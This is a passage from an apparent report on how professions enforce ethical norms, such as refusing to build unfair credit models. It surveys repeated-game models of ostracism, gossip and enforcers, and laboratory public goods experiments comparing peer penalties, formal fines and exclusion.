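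Shapiro and Stiglitz applied similar reasoning to jobs in 1984. In their model, which Wolitzky calls seminal, dismissal hurts workers because their jobs pay more than unemployment is worth to them and because finding another job takes time. Likewise, a company that loses its data scientists suffers only to the extent that their replacements cost more, take time to find or do worse work.

Ghosh and Ray found in 1996 that having some habitual cheats among potential new partners can support cooperation, because it makes abandoning a good partner risky. For example, a lender that cannot tell good data scientists from bad ones has more to lose if a team it trusts leaves. A public certificate of competence would reduce that risk by helping clients find good replacements, whether those clients were honest or had violated the norm.

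A violator can also pay existing partners to stay. Wolitzky describes a lending model by Karlan and colleagues in which this limits the threat of exclusion. Suppose team A gains 10 by cheating team B. A's relationship with B is worth 2 to A, and its relationship with team C is worth 12. If both cut A off, A loses 14 and ends up 4 worse off. But if C's only reason to cut A off is to protect its relationship with B, which is worth 3 to C, A can pay C 3 to keep dealing and still come out 5 ahead. The less that teams enforcing a norm gain from one another, the less a violator has to pay to keep dealing with them.

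Karlan and colleagues tested the model with survey data from two shantytown communities in Lima. Chains of acquaintances helped residents borrow from one another, and the value of each chain depended largely on its weakest tie.

### Enforcement among strangers

People normally need to know who broke a norm before they can refuse to deal with that person. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that a norm can in principle survive without that knowledge. In their models, people meet in random pairs, do not recognise each other and see only what their own partner does. Each person cooperates until a partner cheats them, and from then on cheats everyone they meet. The cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it, and fear of this deters people from cheating.

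The infection can at most double in each round, so it needs about ten rounds to spread through a profession of 1,000. With the figures above, the original cheat loses roughly 7, too little to deter cheating that gains 10. More patient people would give more weight to losses in later rounds. A single mistake could also end cooperation for everyone, so Ellison modified the rule to let cooperation restart from time to time. The modified rule stays nearly efficient when small errors occur.

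In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, each person has a small, independent chance of being someone who always cheats. Cooperation then collapses in a large enough anonymous population, however patient the others are. One more habitual cheat barely changes how people behave overall, so a calculating person can act like one without consequences. Letting people recognise their partners is not enough if each pair meets only rarely. Gossip can prevent the collapse, because when partners tell each other what they think of everyone else, information spreads fast enough for people to punish whoever cheated.

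Public distrust of a profession has a similar weakness, because it punishes all members together. In the earlier example, each unfair credit model lowered the payoff of all ten teams by 3. A team in a group of ten therefore has some reason for restraint, but a team among thousands has almost no effect on the profession's reputation. Wolitzky reports the general result that a single overall measure, such as the pollution in a shared water source, gives individuals very weak incentives once the population is large.

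Kandori also offered a more practical solution, in which each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes by a fixed rule. With such labels, a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome, and strangers need to know only each other's labels. Someone still has to update the labels, which is close to the job Hadfield and Weingast gave their classifying institution.

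A record with too little detail can lead people to punish the wrong party. Suppose a register shows that a team walked out on a client but gives no reason. The team may have broken its word, or it may have refused to deal with a violator. In many models, people stop punishing if doing so spoils their own record. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky found that this problem can be avoided when people can punish by leaving, provided nobody is tempted to leave a partner who behaves well. Refusing work meets this condition because turning down good work from an honest client usually brings no profit. Cheating a violator in return doesn't meet it, because cheating an honest partner would also be profitable.

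More detailed records can, however, undermine cooperation. Bhaskar and Thomas studied lenders who see a borrower's recent history. If lenders see the exact dates, they will lend to someone whose only default is about to drop off the record. This weakens the penalty for slightly more recent defaults, and so on until cooperation breaks down. Cooperation returns if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted during the period. A disciplinary register could likewise show that a breach occurred within the past five years without giving the date.

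### Punishing those who will not punish

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, address the second-order free rider. In their model, a group produces something together over a fixed number of rounds. At the start of each round, one member's vote is enough to expel another. The remaining members then choose whether to contribute. An expelled member spends one round outside, which is worse than belonging to a group where nobody contributes.

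A rule called Banishment requires members to expel anyone who did not contribute, voted to expel someone without cause, or failed to vote against an offender. In the ten-team example, a team that kept trading with the violator avoided losing 2 in subcontracts. Under Banishment, the other eight adherents would stop dealing with that team as well.

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, the threat of expulsion can sustain cooperation despite the fixed end date. Such a date would normally destroy cooperation, because nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so nobody fears losing cooperation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But because nobody contributes in the last round, members lose nothing by voting to expel someone then. The threat is therefore believable, and it supports contributions in every earlier round if members are patient and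 being expelled is worse for them than contributing. On this reasoning, even a project team that will disband in a year could enforce a norm.

The argument assumes that members lose nothing directly by voting to expel someone. If they lose even a little, they won't bother in the last round, and the earlier threats that depend on that vote fail too. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen address this by adding "a little morality", a slight satisfaction from punishing wrongdoers. This satisfaction makes cooperation before the last round the only stable outcome, and it can outweigh small losses from voting. In the ten-team example, it would have to be more than slight to outweigh the 2 that each team gives up by refusing.

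The same threats can enforce a bad norm. In one of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples, six people play two rounds. If everyone does what is best for the group, each earns 100 a round, or 200 in all. If everyone follows a harmful custom in the first round, each earns 25 in that round and 100 in the second, or 125 in all. Someone who breaks the custom alone earns 40 in the first round, but the others then expel that person, who loses 150. Each person therefore follows the custom. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention customary wages and the shunning of Black workers as customs that could survive in this way.

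### Why a victim may keep quiet

Peers cannot punish a breach by refusing to work with the offender if the victim conceals it. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that harsh penalties can lead victims to do so. In their model, Ann, Bob and Carol work in pairs, and each pair meets at random times that the third person cannot see. At each meeting, both partners choose how much effort to make. An effort of *a* lowers the payoff of the person who makes it by *a*² and raises the partner's by *a* + *a*². If both make effort *a*, each gains *a*. Someone who makes no effort while the partner makes effort *a* gains *a* + *a*².

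The longer people expect to work together, the more effort they can demand of each other. In a model with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, each pair meets at a rate equal to the rate at which people discount the future. A pair who can punish only each other can sustain an effort of 1. If everyone had to disclose every meeting, a cheat would lose both partners, so each pair could sustain an effort of 2. If Bob and Carol report honestly but Ann might cheat Carol before Bob can warn her, the effort that can be sustained is 1.25.

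Now suppose all three work at 1.25 and Ann cheats Bob. If Bob tells Carol, they both shun Ann forever. Bob and Carol can then punish only each other, so their effort falls to 1, and his dealings with Carol are worth 1 + 1² = 2 to him. If he says nothing, Carol still works at 1.25, and he can gain 1.25 + 1.25² ≈ 2.81 by making no effort himself. He therefore does better by staying silent and cheating her. Bob will report honestly only if the group works at 1 or less, which any two people could have managed without the community. Ali and Miller prove that, in groups of any size, permanent ostracism never does better than pairs who police themselves.

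Forgiveness can solve the problem, because if Ann will eventually return, Bob has a reason to stay in good standing so that he can work with her again. With the rates used here, temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion in any group of four or more. Offenders in Ali and Miller's construction return at separate random times, and the advantage would disappear if the group forgave everyone at once.

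A milder penalty could deter more breaches if it made witnesses more willing to speak. With the earlier figures, permanent refusal fails to deter a gain of 10 when peers learn of half the breaches, because the expected loss is only 9. If peers learned of 90 percent under a ten-period exclusion, the expected loss would be 10.6, which is enough to deter the breach. No evidence here shows how much more often witnesses would speak, but a refusal network has good reason to set an end date for its penalties.

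The model leaves out false accusations, since people in it can hide evidence but not invent it. Bob's motive for staying silent is also unusually calculating, because he wants to exploit Carol while she still trusts him. Real witnesses often keep quiet for a simpler reason, which is fear of retaliation. Wolitzky cites a study by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels of eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers often rated a buyer soon after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings in return.

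One remedy is to leave only one side able to cheat. According to Ali and Miller's *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (2022), the need for honest reports keeps trade small when both sides are tempted to cheat, but does not limit it when only one is. For example, a client who pays in advance can no longer cheat the team by withholding payment.

Another remedy is to make public who has worked with whom. If everyone knows that Ann and Bob worked together, Bob's silence about the job looks suspicious, and permanent ostracism works again. A public list of who built which credit model could have this effect, but only if the builders can also prove what happened. Ali and Miller find that if the list proves only that two people worked together, the offender and the victim will both claim that all went well.

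### Dividing the work with specialists

Communities have more trouble enforcing norms as they spread out. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, models traders at different geographic, economic or social distances from one another. Distant traders have more to gain from honest trade, but they meet less often and hear less about each other's cheating. Honesty is therefore self-enforcing only between traders who are close enough to each other. In a small enough world, that includes everyone, but once the world grows past that size, the range of self-enforcing honesty is likely to shrink. Paying an outside enforcer is worthwhile only in a large world, and even then traders may be no better off than those in a small community that governs itself.

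Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* explores a compromise in which a monitor in each small market uses local knowledge to detect cheating and shares the news with the other monitors. A profession could copy this with local chapters that investigate complaints and share their findings nationally, while individual practitioners still refuse to work with offenders.

Courts and communities also suit different kinds of dealings. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, adapt Dixit's model to partners who never meet again. In their model, everyone reports honestly, but news is less likely to arrive the further it travels. Courts can order a cheat to pay damages, though they understand the trade less well than insiders do. In the paper's numerical example, a victim with a valid claim wins 45 percent of the time, damages are 1.5 times the value of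 the deal, and suing costs as much as an ordinary deal is worth. Suing is therefore worthwhile only for deals at least about one and a half times the ordinary size.

Communities tend to enforce honest dealing better when deals are less valuable, because a large enough gain from cheating outweighs the loss of future partners. For a technical profession, this suggests that colleagues should police everyday shortcuts and an official body should police rare, lucrative breaches. There may be deals of intermediate value that neither can police alone.

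Masten and Prüfer find that community penalties strengthen courts by adding to what a cheat loses, but that courts weaken community penalties because people who can sue are more willing to deal with a known cheat. A licensing board could weaken peer penalties in the same way. A lender might hire a team that its peers avoid, reasoning that the team still has its licence and that the board will deal with any trouble.

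Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, ask who should punish whom. In their basic model, everyone sees what everyone else does, and one member of the group can stop producing and become an enforcer, who can harm violators at some loss to themselves. When enforcement is effective enough, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish each violator once, as hard as possible, while the other members keep cooperating and don't punish the violator themselves. The group disciplines the enforcer by ceasing to cooperate if the enforcer fails to punish.

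Adding a group penalty to official punishment can leave violators better off, because an enforcer who benefits from the group's cooperation will spend on punishment only if that cooperation will continue. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 a period to both the enforcer and the violator. With a discount factor of *δ* = 0.9, the enforcer will spend up to 27 on a punishment to preserve it. If the group also stops cooperating for one period after a breach, the violator loses 2.7 in present value. The enforcer loses the same amount and so will spend 2.7 less on punishment. If each unit of spending does 2 units of harm, official punishment falls by 5.4, which is more than the violator loses from the group's penalty. If each unit does only 0.5 of harm, official punishment falls by just 1.35, and the group's penalty is worth adding.

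This trade-off arises because a general loss of cooperation hurts the enforcer as well as the violator. Refusing to work with violators, by contrast, hurts only them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky allow for this targeted exclusion in an extension of their model, and find that a group with weak enforcement should combine it with official punishment. That fits a voluntary society like ACM, whose expulsions mean little to most practitioners, such as a data scientist who never publishes. Shunning adds less where a board can end a violator's career.

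Enforcers are most likely to be worth having when members are patient, the group is large or punishment is effective. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also calculate when a group is certain to do better without enforcers. For a group of ten with *δ* = 0.9, this is certain only if each unit spent on punishment harms the violator by about 0.011 units or less. The theory therefore gives large professions little reason to do without enforcers altogether, although it assumes that the group can see when an enforcer fails and will respond.

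### What changes for salaried professionals

Most of these models describe independent people who choose their own partners and keep whatever they gain. An employed data scientist, however, works with the colleagues the company assigns, and the company keeps most of the profit from a breach.

| Model | What the result depends on | What is different for an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence condition | The violator keeps the gain and bears the loss; partners are free to refuse | The employer keeps most of the gain and can discipline staff who refuse |
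| Kandori; Ellison | Strangers meet at random, and victims can stop cooperating with everyone | Colleagues meet daily, and an employee who stops cooperating loses the job |
| Hirshleifer and Rasmusen | Expelling someone is free, and members see who failed to vote | Only managers can dismiss people, and colleagues may have to take on the extra work |
| Ali and Miller | Meetings are private, and witnesses can show their evidence | Company records show who worked together, but confidentiality terms may keep the evidence inside |
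| Dixit | News travels less easily over greater distances | News may cross a large company quickly and still not get out |
| Masten and Prüfer | Partners never meet again, and everyone reports honestly | A witness may have to keep working for the person they reported |
| Acemoglu and Wolitzky | Producers can stop cooperating if enforcers fail | Employees who need a licence to keep their jobs cannot easily abandon a failing board |

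The most important change is to the gain from the breach. Suppose a manager orders an analyst to deploy the unfair credit model and will dismiss the analyst for refusing. Let *r* be how much better this job is, per period, than the analyst's next best option. Refusing costs *r* in every future period. Obeying costs *v* in every future period if peers find out and all refuse to work with the analyst, so the expected cost per period is *p* · *q* · *v*. An analyst who considers only these costs refuses the order if

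*p* · *q* · *v* > *r*.

The discount factor drops out of this condition because a patient analyst cares more about both future colleagues and keeping the job, and the two effects cancel. In the earlier condition, patience made people behave better. With *v* = 2, universal refusal by peers and a one-in-two chance of discovery, the analyst obeys whenever the job is worth over 1 more per period than the alternative.

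Stronger peer pressure on the analyst may not be enough, because the company can compensate the analyst for lost work. If obeying the company costs the analyst 9 in future work and earns the company 10, a bonus of 9 leaves the analyst no worse off and the company 1 ahead. The company's gain from a credit model also grows with the number of loans, while the amount one analyst can lose is limited. Refusals aimed at the company are therefore more likely to match what it stands to gain.

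Managers may be easier to influence than the company as a whole, because they also belong to communities outside work. In *Employment and Community*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky model workers and managers who also provide benefits to a shared community. The threat of losing those benefits can lead managers to treat workers less harshly. The model concerns monitoring and favours at work, not ethical breaches, but by similar reasoning, a manager who values the respect of other data scientists might hesitate to dismiss someone for refusing an unfair project.

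Peers can also lower *r*. If adherents promise to hire anyone dismissed for keeping the norm, the analyst loses less by refusing. In the example above, a job offer that brought *r* down from 1.5 to 0.5 would change the analyst's choice without any shunning. It would also avoid much of the secrecy problem, since the analyst has good reason to tell the new employer what happened.

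## Laboratory experiments on peer and formal sanctions

In models of repeated dealings, self-interested people penalise a violator only when they gain from doing so. Laboratory experiments show that many people will give up money to penalise a free rider even when they have nothing to gain. Groups that allow such peer penalties often cooperate well, especially if they chose the arrangement themselves and can see exactly what each member contributed. Formal penalties work too, but groups often reject them when they have to pay for them in advance. Most participants are students playing for small sums, so the results are a better guide to how people respond to each arrangement than to how well either would work in a profession.

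### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. In a common version, five people each receive 20 points and decide how many to put into a shared account, keeping the rest. The experimenter doubles the points in the account and divides them equally among the five. Each point contributed therefore returns 0.4 points to every player, including the contributor.

Each player ends with 40 points if all five contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player loses a net 0.6 points for each point contributed, so one who cares only about money will keep everything, whatever the others do. If one player does this while the other four contribute everything, the free rider ends with 52 and the others with 32 each. The ten teams deciding whether to accept an unfair credit model had the same kind of choice.

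Experimenters add peer penalties by letting players see one another's contributions and then pay to reduce someone's earnings, often by 4 points for each point they spend. If all four contributors spend a point on the free rider, the free rider loses 16 and ends with 36, less than the 40 they would have earned by contributing. The four punishers end with 31 each. If one contributor leaves the punishing to the other three, becoming a second-order free rider, the original free rider ends with exactly 40 and the second-order free rider with 32, one more than each punisher. If two hold back, the original free rider ends with 44 and again earns more than by contributing.

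Under a formal penalty, which the group or the experimenter fixes in advance, every player is automatically fined a set amount for each point kept. Any fine above 0.6 per point makes contributing the better choice. A fine of 0.8 would take 16 points from the free rider, as much as the four punishers took together.

If everyone cares only about money and knows when the experiment will end, the threat of peer penalties isn't credible, because punishing others costs money. Groups should therefore prefer formal fines whenever having them costs less than the 20 points that each member gains from full cooperation.

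### Votes on peer and formal penalties

Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *State or Nature?*, tested this prediction with 375 students at Brown University, who played for money in fixed groups of five. The game had six phases of four periods each. Most groups voted on whether to use peer penalties or formal fines, either before three of the phases or before all six. A group that chose fines then voted on whether to fine points kept or points contributed, and on how large the fine should be. The fining scheme had no fixed cost in some sessions, but in others it cost each member 5 points a period, even if nobody was fined.

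Groups chose formal fines in 75 of 87 votes (86 percent) when there was no fixed cost, but in 27 of 96 (28 percent) when there was one. Each member of a fully cooperating group would still have had 35 points after paying the 5-point fixed cost, compared with 20 if no one cooperated, so standard theory predicts that groups would choose the fines in every vote.

The theory failed because peer penalties worked much better than it predicted. Groups that used them in at least two phases averaged 31.1 points per member per period in the first such phase and 36.6 in the last. Penalties became rarer as contributions rose, so the groups lost fewer points to punishment. In the second half of the game, contributions exceeded 90 percent under both peer penalties and fines. At that level, members of a group using fines with the fixed cost each earned 33 to 35 points before paying any fines, less than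 members of practised groups earned with peer penalties. Without the fixed cost, groups earned about the same under either arrangement in the later phases. Contributions in the control groups, which had no penalties, began at about half and then declined.

At first, average earnings were higher under fines than under peer penalties. Groups needed practice before the threat of peer penalties alone kept most members contributing. Members of a profession with high turnover might never get that practice.

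*Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011), a companion experiment at the University of Copenhagen, gives more complete evidence on earnings. The experimenters set the terms of the fines instead of leaving them to the players. The fines were either 0.8 per point kept, which was enough to deter free riding, or 0.4, which was too low. Their fixed cost was either 2 or 8 points per member. The 52 groups of five each voted six times, choosing each time between two of three options: peer penalties, fines and no penalties.

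| Fine per point kept | Fixed cost | Groups that chose fines over peer penalties in the final vote | Earnings with peer penalties | Earnings with fines | Earnings with no penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 of 14 | 38.7 | 36.2 | 33.4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 of 12 | 37.1 | 29.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 4 of 14 | 36.8 | 30.2 | 28.4 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0 of 12 | 29.6 | 19.1 | 24.2 |

Earnings are average points per member per period. Figures for peer penalties and fines come from the last phase, and those for no penalties come from the phase before. The exception is the 19.1 for the weak, expensive fine, which no group chose in the last phase. That figure comes from the earlier phase and is based on only two groups.

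Groups with peer penalties earned the most in every row of the table, but the groups had chosen their own sanctions. Groups whose members trusted one another may have been more willing to forgo fines, and they would probably have done well under any arrangement. The table therefore does not show what a group that chose fines would have earned with peer penalties.

In the first vote, about four in five groups preferred no penalties to letting members punish one another. By the fourth vote, between half and two-thirds of groups chose peer penalties over none. Members tended to vote for whichever arrangement had earned them more so far.

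Markussen and colleagues also tested whether choosing its own arrangement affects how well a group does. They assigned six groups to the same sequence of arrangements that four other groups had reached by voting. When both sets first used peer penalties, the groups that had voted for them earned 35.6 points per member per period, compared with 22.7 for the groups that had been assigned them. With so few groups, the size of the effect is uncertain. Kamei and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction, but the statistical evidence was weaker, and the more cooperative students had tended to choose peer penalties. Still, a refusal norm that practitioners adopt for themselves may well work better than one set by an employer or a professional society.

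Voting also raised contributions under fines that were too small to deter anyone. Groups that had voted for the 0.4 fine contributed 13.7 points on average, against 11.5 in groups that Markussen and colleagues had assigned to it. One explanation is that members took the vote as a sign that others meant to contribute. If so, even a mild penalty such as ACM's letter of admonishment could influence members who had voted to adopt it, but have little effect on those who joined afterward.

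### Paying for a police force

In the voting experiments, everyone had to pay once the majority chose fines. A voluntary society cannot rely on everyone paying, because members may leave the cost of enforcement to others. Sigmund, De Silva, Traulsen and Hauert modelled this problem in 2010. People in their model can contribute to a shared project, free ride or stay out. Contributors can also punish free riders themselves, which costs nothing when there are none, or pay in advance for an organisation to do it. The advance payment is the same regardless of the number of free riders.

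In the model, the organisation survives only if it also penalises people who contribute to the project but do not pay for enforcement. Advance payment makes these second-order free riders easy to identify, because a missing payment is visible even when everyone contributes to the project. With peer penalties, nobody can tell who would fail to punish until someone does not contribute.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the model with 20 groups of five. In each round, players could take a safe €0.40 or join a public goods game in which contributors put in €0.50 and the experimenters multiplied the total by 3.1. Players could punish a free rider directly, paying €0.50 to take away €1. They could also pay €0.50 in advance to what the experimenters called the police, and each payment took €1 from every free rider.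 Eight groups had both options in the 25-round main game. After round 10, anyone who contributed but did not punish faced the same penalty as a free rider.

From then on, the police became the main form of punishment. In the last ten rounds, a majority of players paid for the police 87.5 percent of the time on average, and there was no round in which a majority used peer penalties. Fewer people free rode, but earnings fell. With full cooperation, each player would have made €1.05 a round without punishment, or €0.55 if everyone paid for the police. In groups that had only the police option, actual earnings dropped by about a third when the penalty for not paying began, and Traulsen and colleagues note that those groups would have done better to switch to peer penalties.

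If the other four players are paying for the police, a fifth who contributes to the project but stops paying saves €0.50 and loses €4 in penalties. All five would gain if they gave up the police together and kept contributing, but each would lose by going first. The paper's title therefore overstates the case, since paying €0.50 to avoid losing €4 is weak evidence of which system a person prefers. When whole groups could decide together, as in the Brown and Copenhagen experiments, most rejected expensive enforcement.

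The result is more useful for explaining why official enforcement lasts. A statutory board works similarly, because a practitioner who stops paying the licence fee loses the licence even if their work is blameless. The board can therefore survive long after its members would prefer a cheaper alternative.

A body with a small budget also has to decide whom to penalise first. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) compared four rules in groups of four students. Penalties from an enforcement fund went only to those who had contributed too little to the project, only to those who had paid too little into the fund, or to both, in one order or the other. When a token in the fund bought only one token of penalty, contributions were highest if those who had underpaid the fund were penalised before low contributors. Starting with low contributors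 used up the money, so people could safely stop paying into the fund. When each token bought three tokens of penalty, either order worked.

Higher contributions did not make the groups richer, because members kept paying into a fund they no longer needed. The rule that penalised only non-payers did worse. Under this rule, members paid generously into the fund, which built up a surplus, but contributed little to the project. This is similar to a professional society enforcing payment of dues while ignoring its members' conduct.

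In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) made one member of each six-person group a leader, who could use money from the other five to punish members and keep whatever was left over. Eight of the 27 groups that funded their leaders reached contributions above 80 percent, compared with none of the 18 groups whose leaders received their money from the experimenters. Ten leaders punished both free riders and members who did not pay the leader, and their groups did best. Seven punished only free riders and soon ran short of support.

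Another five leaders punished only people who did not pay them. These leaders earned 42.8 tokens a period more than their followers, while leaders who punished both kinds of free rider earned only 5.2 more. The two types of leader did not clearly differ in profit, so a leader had no strong financial reason to protect the shared project. This failing differs from capture because such a leader serves neither the public nor the members. Unlike the followers in this experiment, however, members of a real professional society can resign.

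A group may not need an organisation if one member can punish more easily than the rest. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* describes an experiment in which a single punisher was enough to deal with a free rider. When punishing cost some members less than others, groups left the job to the strongest member without having to discuss it, and wasted less effort. In a profession, the strongest member might be a large employer or a famous researcher who can easily afford to turn down a contract. The rest would then depend heavily on that member's judgement.

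### Misdirected penalties and retaliation

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a public goods game played by 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some this cancelled out the benefit of allowing punishment. Punishment of high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. The Brown and Copenhagen results come from places where it is fairly rare, so they probably overstate how well peer enforcement works.

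At Brown, less than 8 percent of the points that players spent on punishment were used against people who had contributed more than the typical member of their group. Kamei and colleagues also found that voting can restrain such punishment. When groups set up formal fines, 13.3 percent of individual votes were for fining contributions to the shared account, but this option won in only 12 of 532 group decisions, and each time the group then set the fine at zero. One person can impose a peer penalty on a high contributor without anyone's agreement, whereas a formal rule against contributing needs the support of a majority.

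Unofficial collective decisions can also have this advantage. A refusal network could require several members to agree before anyone acts, making it more like a governing body. *Punishment*, a research review, reports mixed laboratory results for peer penalties but finds that they promote cooperation better when people decide on them by consensus. Requiring agreement offers no protection when most members share the bad norm. For example, if most teams think that publishing unflattering test results is disloyal, they will vote against a team that publishes them.

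Revenge probably explains some of the misdirected punishment. In Copenhagen, players did not know who had punished them, but low contributors who had just been punished became more likely to punish others. Generous contributors who had been punished were later more likely to vote for formal fines over peer penalties. Markussen and colleagues connect this with John Locke's argument that people accept government partly because they are too partial and vengeful to judge their own cases.

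Retaliation becomes easier when people know who punished them. Nikiforakis showed in 2008 that players who could immediately punish their punishers did so, which increased losses and made people less willing to punish free riders. Contributions no longer rose over time. Kamei and colleagues also let players identify their punishers, but peer penalties worked at least as well as before. In their experiment, players had to wait until the next period to retaliate, and everyone could see the full record of who had punished whom. The delay may have given players time to calm down, and the open record let third parties punish someone who retaliated unfairly.

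For a refusal network, these results favour open and documented refusals over private ones. If other adherents can see why a team refused to work with someone, they can support the team when the violator tries to retaliate. Client confidentiality and the risk of defamation claims still make open refusals difficult.

These results assume that players know who contributed what. *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (2017) reports a later voting experiment in which some reports of contributions had a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Groups strongly favoured the arrangement with more accurate information, and errors reduced support for peer penalties more than for formal ones. Accurate information is hard to get in technical work. For example, outsiders may be unable to tell an unfair credit model from a fair one without the lender's data, which is a reason to prefer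 a board that can demand it.

### Excluding free riders

Taking points from someone only roughly models refusing to work with them. Experiments on exclusion model it more closely. In *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) put 128 students into groups of 16 for games of 15 periods. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a period, and every dollar put into the shared account returned 0.2 to each member. Each member would therefore earn 32 experimental dollars a period if everyone contributed fully, and 10 if nobody contributed.

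In the expulsion games, players saw one another's contributions after every period except the last and could vote to remove anyone. If at least half voted to remove a player, that player moved permanently to a second group, where players received only 5 experimental dollars a period. Each player who voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar, worth about one US cent.

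When groups could expel members by majority vote, contributions rose to nearly 100 percent, and groups expelled only the lowest contributors. Earnings were clearly higher than without expulsion, even after counting the losses of expelled members. In many experiments with ordinary peer penalties, by contrast, the cost of punishing uses up much of the gain. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that expulsion worked better because it was a harsher penalty, because majorities targeted it more accurately, and because everyone saw the first few members expelled.

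In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model of ostracism, even a slight cost of voting could make cooperation collapse unless people took some satisfaction in punishing. These students paid a small charge to vote, so at least some of them seem to have had such a motive. But contributions fell sharply in the last period, when nobody could vote any more. Most players had been responding to the threat of a vote and had not come to value contributing for its own sake. Colleagues' disapproval may likewise have less effect on a practitioner who is close to retirement or about to leave for another field.

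A threat must remain in place to stay effective. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* extends the experiment to groups that could expel members only once, after round 5 of 15. In one version, players could also vote after round 10 on punishing the remaining members, and the threat of this vote raised contributions in the rounds before it.

Expulsion by majority vote is still closer to the procedure of a voluntary society than to scattered refusals. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) tested something closer to a refusal network, in which people warn strangers about a former partner. They ran the experiment with 216 participants in sessions of 24. Participants played in groups of four and changed groups after every round, never meeting the same person twice within a game. Each game lasted six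 rounds, and a player could contribute up to 10 points per round, or 60 in all.

| Game | Average total contribution, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No communication | 17.5 |
| Players could send a note about someone to that person's next group | 29.8 |
| Players could send notes, and the next group could exclude one person for a round | 42.9 |

The warnings alone raised contributions by about 12 points, and the power to exclude added another 13. The last figure counts an excluded player's contribution as zero, so it understates how cooperative the remaining players were. Contributions declined from round to round in the first two games but rose in the third. Contributions in the third game were higher even in the first round, before anyone had received a note, which suggests players changed their behaviour as soon as they knew others could warn about them and exclude them.

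Excluded players returned after one round and then contributed about as much as players who had never been excluded. Ali and Miller favour temporary exclusion because, in their model, it encourages victims to report. Feinberg and colleagues add another reason to set an end date, since a short exclusion seems enough to change how people behave, though they did not compare it with a longer one.

Participants also showed little of the reluctance to report that is a problem in real professions. They sent notes more than 80 percent of the times they could, and wrote more often about people who had contributed less than others in the group. However, writing a note cost nothing, and unlike colleagues at work, the writer would never meet the person described again in that game.

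Players in both experiments lost little or nothing by excluding a free rider. In Feinberg and colleagues' game, three full contributors who play with a complete free rider earn 15 points each. If they exclude the free rider, the experimenters multiply their contributions by 1.5 instead of 2, and they still earn 15 each. In the other experiment, when a group of 16 expels someone who gives nothing, the remaining members lose only the charge for voting and the chance that the person might have reformed.

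In a profession, the violator is often a useful partner. A team that deploys unfair credit models may also be the best database builder available, so refusing to deal with it means giving up good work. These experiments show that exclusion can be very effective when the target has little to offer, but not that people would keep refusing when they lose as much as adherents did in the earlier ten-team example, which was 2 points per refusal. Exclusion is therefore likely to work best against incompetent practitioners, whom colleagues can avoid at little loss, and less well against able ones who break the norm for profit.

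### Whether reading a code changes decisions

Few experiments use professional software developers. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when deciding what to do, and observed no effect on their answers compared with a control group.

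This supports Wheeler's doubt that a statement of principles will change much by itself. With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and people's answers about imaginary cases may differ from what they do at work. Some participants may also have known what the code would recommend without reading it, so reading it would not have changed their answers.

The experiment tested a code that participants could ignore without risking membership, work or reputation, so the result is weak evidence of how a code with penalties would work. Participants also answered alone, so the experiment could not test whether a shared code leads people to expect that their colleagues will refuse too.

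### From student games to professions

The most important difference between a public goods game and a technical profession is who gets hurt. In the game, a free rider takes money from the people who can punish them. When a team deploys an unfair credit model, most of the harm falls on loan applicants, who are not in the group. Other teams suffer only through the damage to public trust, and some may hope to win similar contracts, so they have less reason to punish than the players in any of these experiments.

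Evidence that peer penalties sustain cooperation does not by itself show that they protect the public, because high cooperation within a group can be bad for everyone outside it. Suppose five consultancies agree to keep their prices high. Each would gain by undercutting the others, so the agreement survives only if the group penalises those who do. The payoffs would resemble those of a public goods game, and an experimenter would record a successful solution to the free-rider problem, even though clients would be paying more.

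The experiments also simplify both systems. Players who can penalize their peers get free and usually perfect information about what others did, and nobody can dispute that keeping 20 points means contributing none, as the lender could dispute that its model was unfair. Formal fines fall on every violator at once, with no complaint, hearing or appeal. The governing body in the Brown experiment was a line of computer code, so there was no risk of delay, neglect or capture. Real boards and real colleagues would both perform worse than they do in the experiments, which cannot show whose performance would drop more.

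The small stakes add to the uncertainty. Students at Brown earned about $24.50 each from the main part of the voting experiment, and a vote to expel someone cost about a cent. Larger gains make cheating more tempting, but larger losses make people more careful about punishing. These low-stakes results do not show which effect would be stronger when a contract or career depends on the choice.

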